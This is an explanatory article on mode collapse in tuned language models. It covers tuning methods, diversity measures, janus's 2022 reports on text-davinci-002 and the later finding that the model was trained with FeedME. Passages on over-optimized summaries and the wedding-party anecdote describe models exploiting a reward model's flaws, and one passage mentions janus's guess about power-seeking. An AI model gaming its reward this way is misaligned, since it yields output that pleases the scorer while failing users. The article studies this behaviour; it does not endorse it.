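# Loss of output diversity in tuned language models: the 2022 text-davinci-002 reports and later measurements

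## How language models are tuned and how output variety is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions and behave well. People generally prefer the tuned model's answers, but if they ask it the same open question many times, the answers tend to resemble one another more than the base model's do. This narrowing is usually called mode collapse. In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus reported a case in text-davinci-002, a model from the company OpenAI. Researchers have since tried to measure the loss and find the part of training that produces it.

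Less variety does no harm on an arithmetic problem if the model's one answer is correct, but it is a real loss for stories or for opinions on contested questions. It also makes repeated sampling less useful. On hard problems, people often sample many attempts and keep the best or most frequent one, which gains little if the attempts are all alike.

### Probabilities, temperature and entropy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different answers.

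Users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Values above 1 flatten them and values below 1 sharpen them, until near 0 the top token wins every time.

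Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. In a hypothetical case, a prompt asks for a random integer from 0 to 100, and each integer is a single token. A model that gives all 101 integers equal probability has an entropy of $\log_2 101$, or 6.66 bits. If it instead gives one number half the probability and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 100, the entropy drops to 4.32 bits. Since $2^{4.32}$ is 20, the model's output is then as unpredictable as an even choice among 20 numbers, even though all 101 can still come up.

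In that example the favourite is 100 times as likely as any other number. Temperature 2 cuts the ratio to its square root, 10, and the favourite's share falls from 50% to about 9%. A stronger preference is harder to weaken. If the favourite starts with 99.9% of the probability, it still has 76% at temperature 2. Temperature also acts on every token, so a setting high enough to overcome a strong preference makes broken grammar more likely in the rest of a long answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, calls temperature useless in tuned models, arguing that the distribution is the same at every setting. That is mathematically too strong, but it fairly describes a model that has put nearly all the probability on one token.

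### From base model to tuned model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their recipe became standard. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

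SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples. If 60% of the example stories end happily and 40% sadly, the model scores best by reproducing that split, so in principle SFT narrows a model only as far as its examples are narrow. In practice, overfitting can narrow it further by making the model more certain than its data warrant. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 passes over their examples, although the model was overfitting after the first, because further passes raised the human ratings.

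Next, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a person would prefer. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The rankings are noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

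Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. An algorithm has the model write answers to fresh prompts, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left to itself this would drift towards whatever text exploits the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

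Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as the tuned model moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The penalty also has a bearing on variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit it with preserving diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How much protection it gives depends on $\beta$, as the solution of the objective makes plain:

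$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

At the theoretical optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If one answer's reward is higher by 0.5, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the value used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024). A light penalty therefore permits near-total concentration on answers that the reward model scores only slightly higher. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum.

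Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which turns out to equal $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then train directly on pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising the average of

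$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Preference tuning is the general term for RLHF, DPO and other training on judgements of which answer is better.

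Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from the SFT model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, with no further training. Kirk and colleagues included it as a control, with $N = 16$, because if RLHF loses variety and best-of-N does not, the reward model alone cannot be responsible.

Newer recipes apply these methods in sequence. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the Olmo 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with no KL penalty in the last stage. The models' makers published a checkpoint after every stage.

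### Mode collapse and model collapse

The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which the generator turns too many different inputs into the same output. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution. Real data have many peaks, and a collapsed generator covers only some of them, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. Collapse is rarely total. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives an example of the more common partial collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same dog from different angles.

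Part of the mechanism carries over to language models. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing the one image that looks most real, whatever the input. A reward model is also a fixed scorer, and training that only maximised its score would end at the single highest-scoring answer. The analogy is otherwise loose, because a discriminator keeps learning and can push the generator from one mode to another, which does not happen in an RLHF run with a frozen reward model. For language models, mode collapse means that outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns when many others would be acceptable.

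Model collapse, a separate problem from mode collapse, is the degradation of models trained on machine-made text, including the output of earlier models. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and the damage builds up over successive generations. Mode collapse can occur in a single model after one round of tuning.

### Measures of variety

Entropy works well when the answer is a single number. For longer answers, such as stories, nobody can list every possibility with its probability, so researchers sample several answers and quantify how much they differ, commonly using four measures.

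The simplest counts words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the older "distinct" score divides the number of different n-grams in a sample by the total number. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that this penalises long texts, because common words inevitably come round again. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides instead by the number of different tokens that one would expect from purely random draws:

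$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

with $U$ different tokens among $C$ in total and a vocabulary of $V$. Across ten dialogue systems the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, though only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Later studies apply the formula to n-grams and average over lengths from one to five. They do not all do it the same way: *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises $V$ to the power $n$, and Karouzos and colleagues do not. For short answers the choice hardly matters. For sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000, it changes the score on two-token runs by a factor of two.

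Embedding distance looks at meaning. Sentence-BERT is a family of networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that passages with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity of $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$ is one minus the average over all pairs:

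$$D_{\mathrm{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A third measure scores how much answers agree. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates how likely one passage is to entail another and how likely it is to contradict it. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, average the difference over both directions and all pairs of answers, and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. NLI models were built for single sentences, so researchers compare sentences drawn from the answers, which makes the measure rough for long texts.

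The Vendi Score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, returns to the idea of an effective number, like the 20 numbers in the entropy example. Ecologists count species this way. One fills a $K \times K$ table with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides it by $K$, and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1 and so behave like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

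$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

It runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to $K$, when none has anything in common with another. Its advantage over an average distance appears if one imagines sixteen answers that fall into equal groups, identical within a group and at right angles between groups:

| Groups among 16 answers | Average embedding distance | Vendi Score |
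|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

The average distance barely changes when the number of kinds of answer rises from eight to sixteen. However, Karouzos and colleagues compute both measures from the same embeddings and point out that agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Measures of word variety and measures of variety in meaning can disagree. Suppose a user asks sixteen times for one tip on sleeping better, and four of the answers are "Put your phone away an hour before bed", "Bright screens keep people awake, so switch them off early", "Avoid looking at any display once evening comes" and "Nobody sleeps well after scrolling through social media". These answers contain 34 words with no repeats, so they get the highest possible score on an n-gram measure, even though they all give the same tip. If all sixteen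 answers are like this and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the embedding distance is 0.1 and the Vendi Score is 1.8, equivalent to fewer than two distinct answers. Answers can also differ in meaning while sharing most of their words. Sixteen answers of the form "You should visit Lima", each with a different city, use only 19 different words out of 64. Karouzos and colleagues found the first pattern in stories, where n-gram diversity rose after tuning while embedding distance fell.

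No automatic measure fully matches human judgements of variety. Kirk and colleagues chose EAD, embedding distance and NLI because an evaluation by Tevet and Berant had found that these measures align well with human judgements. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence that automatic measures lag behind human ones. The two readings are compatible, and they are a good reason to distrust a conclusion that rests on a single measure.

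One choice remains, which is what to compare with what. Kirk and colleagues drew $K = 16$ answers to each of $N = 500$ prompts. Write $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$, $O_i[1]$ for the first of them, and $D$ for any of the measures above. Then

$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

$$\text{across-input diversity} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \ldots, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

Per-input diversity measures variation among repeated answers to the same prompt, while across-input diversity measures variation among answers to different prompts. A model that gives one fixed story for each prompt has zero per-input diversity but may have high across-input diversity. A model that steers every prompt towards the same wedding scene also has low across-input diversity, which is more worrying because the user cannot avoid the problem by changing the prompt.

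Measured diversity depends on the sampling settings as well as the formula. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that held 95% of the probability. Both the lower temperature and the restricted set reduce measured diversity for any model, so the scores can be compared between models within each study but not between the two studies.

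## What users reported about text-davinci-002 in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI's customers could send the same prompt to davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and to text-davinci-002, a later version tuned to follow instructions. In OpenAI's web interface, users could colour each token of an answer by its probability and see the most likely alternatives at that position.

janus, who worked at the AI alignment start-up Conjecture, had written a great deal of fiction with base models and found text-davinci-002 oddly repetitive. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), described a few of the findings that September. The fuller account is Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which janus wrote and published on 8 November. It is a collection of examples, since janus moved the planned sections on hypotheses and experiments to another draft. The original title ended with "due to RLHF",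 words that janus removed after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

### The same answer to "are bugs real?"

janus sent text-davinci-002 the question "are bugs real?" repeatedly at temperature 1 and got very similar answers, all to the effect that the question has no one definitive answer. "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions produced almost the same template. davinci's answers to the bug question varied.

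The answers were so similar because text-davinci-002 gave most of their tokens a very high probability, often above 99%. If every token had a probability of 99%, one particular fifty-token answer would make up about 60% of all samples. For a similar prompt, janus also plotted the probabilities of whole sequences. After an opening line break, the next five tokens had a better than even chance of being two more line breaks and the words "There is no", which requires an average probability of at least 87% per token.

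janus first suspected overfitting. The tuning data probably included controversial questions with answers written to alienate nobody, and "are bugs real?" looks enough like such a question to trigger the same reply. This is a plausible account of the example, and it makes the example less interesting. The reply would suit "are ghosts real?" quite well. A user who asks whether bugs exist should also get the same answer every time, and the trouble here is mainly that the answer is silly. Prompts for which many different answers would be equally good make a better test.

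### Favourite random numbers

In one prompt, janus asked for "a random integer between 0 and 100" and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is", so that the model's next token would be the number. A collaborator, Ian McKenzie, plotted the probability of every integer in the range for davinci and text-davinci-002. davinci's distribution was fairly flat, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002's leaned much more strongly towards 97.

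Small changes to a prompt's wording usually didn't change the number text-davinci-002 was most likely to give, although they could reorder the less likely numbers. An entirely different prompt often changed the top number, usually to 97, 33 or 42. The top number's probability ranged from roughly 10% to 70% depending on the prompt, whereas a uniform choice would give each integer just under 1%.

That range covers very different degrees of bias. If the other 100 integers shared the remaining probability equally, a model that gave its favourite a 10% chance would be as unpredictable as an even choice among 87 numbers. With a 70% favourite, it would be as unpredictable as an even choice among 7. The remaining probability was uneven, so both figures are upper limits. A user would need many draws to notice the mildest of these biases and only a handful to notice the strongest.

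Alexander had reported in September that a different prompt made 63 the most likely answer, with a probability of 36%, and that 66 was usually second. Alexander added that the model chose 63 more than 36% of the time. Over many samples at temperature 1, this frequency should match the probability, so either the temperature was lower or there were few samples.

janus also compared the order in which the two models ranked the numbers and found no apparent correlation, except that 42 was often text-davinci-002's favourite too. This matters because tuning could have worked by exaggerating whatever leanings the base model already had. In that case 42 should have been the runaway winner for this prompt, and it was not. janus judged the lack of correlation from the plots and gave no coefficient.

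In a footnote, janus cautioned that text-davinci-002 probably started from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, so its differences from davinci might reflect the change of base model as well as the tuning. But janus also reported that code-davinci-002's number predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's. For random numbers, at least, davinci seems to be a fair stand-in for code-davinci-002.

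Another worry was that the prompt left unclear where the number came from. People are poor at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person's choice should be biased too. janus therefore wrote prompts in which someone rolls a fair die and reports the result. The correct prediction gives each number equal probability, but text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number on the die. Stressing that the number should be random made both models' predictions more even. A prompt that imitated a Python interpreter made them more even still, and gave text-davinci-002 a flatter distribution than davinci.

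janus doubted that human feedback had directly encouraged any of this. Raters who judge one answer at a time could hardly have discouraged it either, because 97 is a perfectly good random integer on any single occasion. The fault appears only when someone looks at many answers together.

### The story of LaMDA's lawyer

The example that most surprised janus was a piece of fiction. In June 2022 Google placed the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he published conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot he believed to be sentient. Lemoine then said that the chatbot had asked for an attorney (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). janus wanted text-davinci-002 to tell the attorney's side of the story as a greentext, a format from the web forum 4chan in which each short line begins with ">" and the narrator is usually called anon.

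In sample after sample, anon, the lawyer, left when the plot had barely begun. janus then restarted the story from a slightly later line and got essentially the same continuations. They differed mainly in how the Google employee took the news, usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and once "crestfallen".

Overfitting is a much less plausible explanation here than for the bug question, because OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few 4chan stories about chatbots that hire lawyers, and even fewer that end with the narrator going home. janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text outside the tuning data. If so, developers could not avoid it just by varying the tuning data on the topics they cared about.

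The example is not enough to support this conclusion, though. OpenAI had not published the tuning data, so the claim that it was unlike greentexts is a guess, though a good one. More importantly, the opening itself may make the ending likely. A lawyer arguing with a stubborn client has an obvious way out, and a base model might produce the same ending. janus did not compare the tuned model's continuations with davinci's continuations of the same opening. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) later made that comparison.

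janus's broader claim rested on long experience of writing with base models. Each time a user samples from a base model, the story tends to take a different course, because the prompt leaves much unsettled: who the characters are, what happened earlier, what sort of text this is. Each sample settles those matters in its own way. text-davinci-002 often gave almost no probability to continuations that made perfect sense and were also accurate and harmless. To janus this looked more like the behaviour of an agent pursuing a goal than that of a simulator of possible texts, though janus did not claim to know the significance of the resemblance. The examples do not require a goal. A model that had become very sure what kind of text it was producing would also keep returning to a few continuations.

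Questions and instructions, the formats most likely to appear in the tuning data, were very likely to trigger the loss of diversity, while some other prompts gave a spread of continuations closer to a base model's. Prompts containing text the model could copy could also trigger it. When one prompt contained a summary, text-davinci-002 repeated it nearly verbatim, and davinci did not.

The template may also have sometimes hidden what the model could do. Another user, Riley Goodside, asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and got descriptions that rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and curved lines. Goodside concluded that the model had not learned what letters look like. janus guessed from the style that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from it after putting varied examples in the prompt.

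### Why not raise the temperature?

Some people told janus that the loss of variety just amounted to a lower temperature. On this view, tuning had sharpened the base model's probabilities, and users could restore the variety by raising the temperature.

janus tried it on the bug question. At temperature 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the answers soon broke down into word salad, but until the first nonsensical token came up they still kept close to the usual template. No setting that janus showed produced answers that were both sensible and varied.

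A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. Suppose that at some point in an answer the template's next word has 99.9% of the probability. Ten sensible alternatives share 0.099%, and 50,000 tokens that would make nonsense share the last 0.001%. The formula for temperature then gives these shares:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template's next word | 99.9% | 98.1% | 68.0% |
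| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.099% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 50,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.001% | 0.6% | 26.7% |

The nonsensical tokens gain the most because there are so many of them. At 1.9, the template's word is still the most likely, but a nonsensical token is five times as likely as a sensible alternative. If every position were like this one, ten tokens would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one nonsensical one.

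The table describes one model at one position, and a base model can also produce nonsense at high temperatures. To test the low-temperature theory one has to compare the two models. Suppose that tuning had only multiplied every raw score $z_i$ by the same constant $c$, greater than 1. The tuned model's probabilities at temperature $T$ would then be

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c z_j/T)}$$

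which are the base model's probabilities at temperature $T/c$. Setting $T = c$ would restore the base model exactly. Tokens would also keep the base model's order at every temperature, because multiplying the scores by a positive constant cannot change which of two is larger.

Dividing the temperature by a constant $c$ would not change which random numbers were most likely, but their order of probability differed between text-davinci-002 and davinci. It also does not explain the results at temperature 1.9, where the tuned model should behave like the base model at $1.9/c$. If $c$ is 1.9 or more, that temperature is 1 or below, where the base model writes coherently, so there should be no nonsense. If $c$ is less than 1.9, nonsense is possible, but the template should have disappeared, because davinci's answers to the bug question already varied at temperature 1. janus saw the template and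 nonsense together, which no value of $c$ explains.

This argument relies on a few samples and assumes that davinci was the base model, an assumption janus had grounds for only in the case of random numbers. It also rules out only the strict version of the theory, so tuning might still have worked mostly by sharpening the distribution, with some changes in the order of probabilities. janus accepted that text-davinci-002's outputs had lower entropy but thought that explaining this as a change in temperature left out too much.

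Other simple repairs fail for a related reason. janus considered cutting the probability of any token that the model was almost certain about. But the model should be almost certain of some tokens, such as the second half of a word it has already started, and suppressing those would produce gibberish. The repair would have to separate reasonable certainty from unreasonable certainty, which is not possible from the probabilities alone.

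### Endings that survive editing

janus's other reason for rejecting the temperature theory was the way whole answers unfolded. The model seemed to return to certain endings even after someone had altered the text on the way there. janus called such an ending an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a state that a system settles into from many different starting points.

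For the test, janus generated an answer to a version of the bug question at temperature 0, then changed a few words partway through, deleted everything after them and let the model continue. Because temperature 0 removes chance, any later difference had to come from the edit.

The original answer opened with the statement that there is no one answer and ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether to believe bugs are real. In one test, janus changed the word "there" in the first sentence to "bugs". The model continued in a way that fit the change, then reached almost the same ending, with the words in a slightly different order. In a more drastic test, janus made the second sentence claim that some people think bugs are real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model's final sentence was identical to the original.

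janus tried several more edits, and one of them worked. The model abandoned its usual ending and concluded that bugs are probably real. Even then it gave most of its tokens a high probability, so the edit had moved the text from one confident path to another without making the model less certain. Most small edits had a more modest effect. The text departed from the template for as long as it needed to make sense of the change, then rejoined it.

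Both tests described above, however, kept the opening claim that there is no one answer, and an essay that begins that way will naturally end by leaving the matter to the reader. A person continuing the edited text might well do the same. The comparison with a base model is therefore crucial, but janus offered only the observation that davinci had shown no corresponding attractors even at low temperature. Another drawback is that temperature 0 shows only the most likely path after each edit, not how many other endings were nearly as likely.

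### Summaries and wedding parties

Two more examples came from older OpenAI experiments in which researchers had trained a model too hard against a reward model. This is usually called over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the text gets worse.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts. Its appendix contains eight summaries from a model that the researchers had deliberately over-optimized. All eight follow one template. Someone "stubbornly" or "obsessively" does something despite a reasonable compromise, followed by three question marks, "negatively effecting" some part of life "thoghtwise", and the summary ends with a profane plea for change that usually closes with "pls halp". A post about a broken fridge becomes a complaint that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The researchers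 remarked that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, and this one does include the fridge, the landlord and the delay. The summaries still varied somewhat in content across prompts, though they had almost no variety of form.

Another result in the same appendix may explain the pleading. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a subreddit for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. A reward model of the same size as the one in the over-optimization experiment scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. Training hard against such a reward model would probably produce summaries that plead for help.

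The wedding party anecdote is second-hand. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus that researchers there once accidentally over-optimized a model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every prompt they tried, all from a collection of fiction, led to text that ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Alexander also tells the anecdote but got it from janus, so his version is not independent. Neither version includes samples.

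janus drew a contrast with text-davinci-002, in which different prompts led to different attractors. The wedding party was a single attractor for every prompt, or at least for every story. janus suggested that a model might first acquire many separate attractors, which then merge as training against the reward continues. janus also saw a possible sign of power-seeking in the section break, on the grounds that it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text, and predicted that further training would make such breaks more common. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not look into the matter.

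A simpler explanation for the difference between the two models is that a sentiment score depends very little on the question, while a helpfulness score depends on what the user asked. The same cheerful scene can therefore get the best sentiment score as the continuation of any story. But a wedding party is a poor answer to a request for a random number, so training for helpfulness does not push a model toward one ending for everything, however long the training lasts.

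The summaries and the wedding parties show that reinforcement learning against a reward model can produce extremely similar outputs. But they come from training runs that had gone well past the useful point, and the sentiment reward did not measure which answers people prefer. They are therefore weak evidence about models that a company has tuned more carefully and judged fit to release.

### The evidence and six claims

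Almost everything janus reported about text-davinci-002 came from prompts that janus or a colleague had chosen, often because the result was striking. The post does not give the fraction of tested prompts that produced collapse, and most examples consist of a few samples in a screenshot. The model was closed, so outsiders could query it but could not examine its weights, tuning data or intermediate versions from its training. Without those versions, they could not attribute a difference to any one stage of training.

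The token probabilities are the best evidence. Ten random numbers drawn from the model reveal little about a distribution over 101 integers, while the probabilities describe it without sampling error. However, OpenAI's interface did not provide probabilities for every token. The probabilities also cover only one step at a time, and a model can have many likely ways to word the next sentence yet always end the text with a wedding.

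*Mysteries of mode collapse* is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. Its observations and its original explanation amount to six separate claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. **Repeated answers to one prompt are nearly the same.** In the terms defined earlier, the tuned model has low per-input diversity compared with its base model.
2. **"Random" numbers are strongly biased, in an order unrelated to the base model's.** The bias and the change of order need separate checks, since a model could have one without the other.
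3. **Stories unlike the tuning data also converge.** A test has to give the base model the same openings, in case the openings themselves suggest the ending.
4. **The change is more than a lower temperature.** If this is right, no temperature setting makes the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's.
5. **Text returns to the same ending after perturbation.** This should happen more often in the tuned model than in the base model after the same edits.
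6. **RLHF is the cause.** Testing this requires models that share a base model and differ only in how developers tuned them.

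## The correction about training, and the retest on text-davinci-003

janus's sixth claim, that RLHF was the cause, was the first to fail. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by another method. Nine months before janus's post, a footnote on the company's website had hinted that the models it offered to customers did not come from the recipe in its paper.

### A footnote in January 2022

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT, the set of models tuned by Ouyang and colleagues, was now the default on the company's API, the service through which customers' software sends prompts to its models. The announcement called RLHF the core technique behind the models and described the training steps, the last of which was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The footnote to the sentence about the new default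 explained that the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI promised to describe this method in a later publication.

Many readers assumed that the models they could use were the ones in the InstructGPT paper. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, published in April 2022, tested whether models could remove particular offensive words from a sentence. It called the tuned models the "InstructGPT counterparts" of GPT-3 and cited Ouyang and colleagues for them. In March 2023, its follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called the tuned models in the same test FeedME, the name OpenAI had since given to the other method.

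janus made the same mistake and corrected it on 19 November 2022, eleven days after publishing *Mysteries of mode collapse*. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus had found the footnote only that day. Apart from the title and a note at the top, the original post stayed as it was, and janus asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it gave RLHF as the model's training.

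janus could not remember how a guess about the training had turned into a fact. For months janus had told dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. janus thought that this silence, from people who seemed likely to know, might have passed for confirmation. Some of them probably were in a position to know, since the original post thanks people at OpenAI for useful discussions. janus apologised for helping to spread the error.

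The behaviour had also made RLHF look likely. A model trained to predict text scores best when its confidence matches the data, so janus thought that extreme confidence in one ending must have come from something else, and reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy. This was a reasonable guess, but having used the behaviour to infer RLHF, janus could not also use it as evidence that RLHF causes such behaviour. Janus also overlooked a simpler possibility, that supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples was responsible.

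janus did not give up the idea that RLHF can cause mode collapse. The over-optimized summaries and the wedding parties had come from training against a reward model, so janus concluded that at least one other method could have the same effect.

### The model index

OpenAI identified the other method on a web page called "Model index for researchers". The page was offline by April 2024, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces its entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality, a method it called FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"). It trained the newer text-davinci-003 using PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons, which is RLHF in the ordinary sense.

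*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also gives the models' ancestry:

| Tuned model | Starting point | Tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | described only as an improved text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |

This confirmed janus's suspicion that davinci was the wrong base model to compare with text-davinci-002. code-davinci-002 had been trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text.

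The index probably appeared in late November 2022, though some people later dated it to October. On 19 November janus still believed that the footnote was all OpenAI had published on the subject. A commenter under the correction then wrote that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and this description already covered text-davinci-003. OpenAI released that model on 28 November, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, and The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes a post about it from the same day by Jan Leike, who co-wrote the January announcement. An earlier version of the index could have gone unnoticed, but there is no evidence of one from the time.

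### What FeedME has in common with RLHF

Both methods use human judgements to select among answers that models have written. Let $q(y|x)$ be the probability that the model supplying the samples gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the chance that a rater gives that answer a 7. The samples that survive the selection then follow the distribution

$$p_{\text{kept}}(y|x) \propto q(y|x)\,s(x,y)$$

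This has the same form as the theoretical optimum of RLHF, which multiplies the reference model's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, but the multiplier in RLHF can be much larger. If raters give one answer a score of 7 in 60% of cases and another in 20%, selection triples the odds of the first relative to the second. In RLHF with a light KL penalty, a small gap in reward can multiply the odds by thousands. FeedME would need several rounds to match that, each using samples from the model that the previous round produced. Five rounds at a factor of three would multiply the odds by 243.

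OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds, but there was probably some accumulation. When a commenter asked where the samples rated 7 had come from, Leike answered "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had gone through RLHF and already had the favourite numbers and endings, text-davinci-002 could have learned them by imitation. As the commenter pointed out, it would then be fair to attribute them to RLHF after all, since FeedME would only have copied its results. But the earlier models could equally have been trained with FeedME, or only on human demonstrations.

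FeedME trains on a fixed set of examples, so it lacks the feedback loop of RLHF. In RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each update changes the answers it writes next. An early lean towards one kind of answer can therefore grow, because the model gets more chances to be rewarded for it. FeedME also has no reward model whose mistakes the language model could learn to exploit. It doesn't use differences in quality among the rejected samples, since those rated 6 and 1 are both left out. As far as the index entry shows, it has no KL penalty either.

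The formula also implies that selection did not cause the preference for the number 97. A rater has no reason to prefer 97 to 41 as a random integer, so $s$ should be about the same for both, and selection should leave their odds unchanged. The preference might instead come from the models that supplied the samples or from the human demonstrations. It might also have arisen because the tuning data contained only a few random numbers and the model trained on them long enough to memorise them.

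### The dispute over OpenAI's disclosure

In February 2025, users of the web forum LessWrong argued over whether OpenAI had lied. One said that OpenAI had definitely lied about its research, or had at least been extremely misleading, for most of 2022, and challenged the others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the index appeared.

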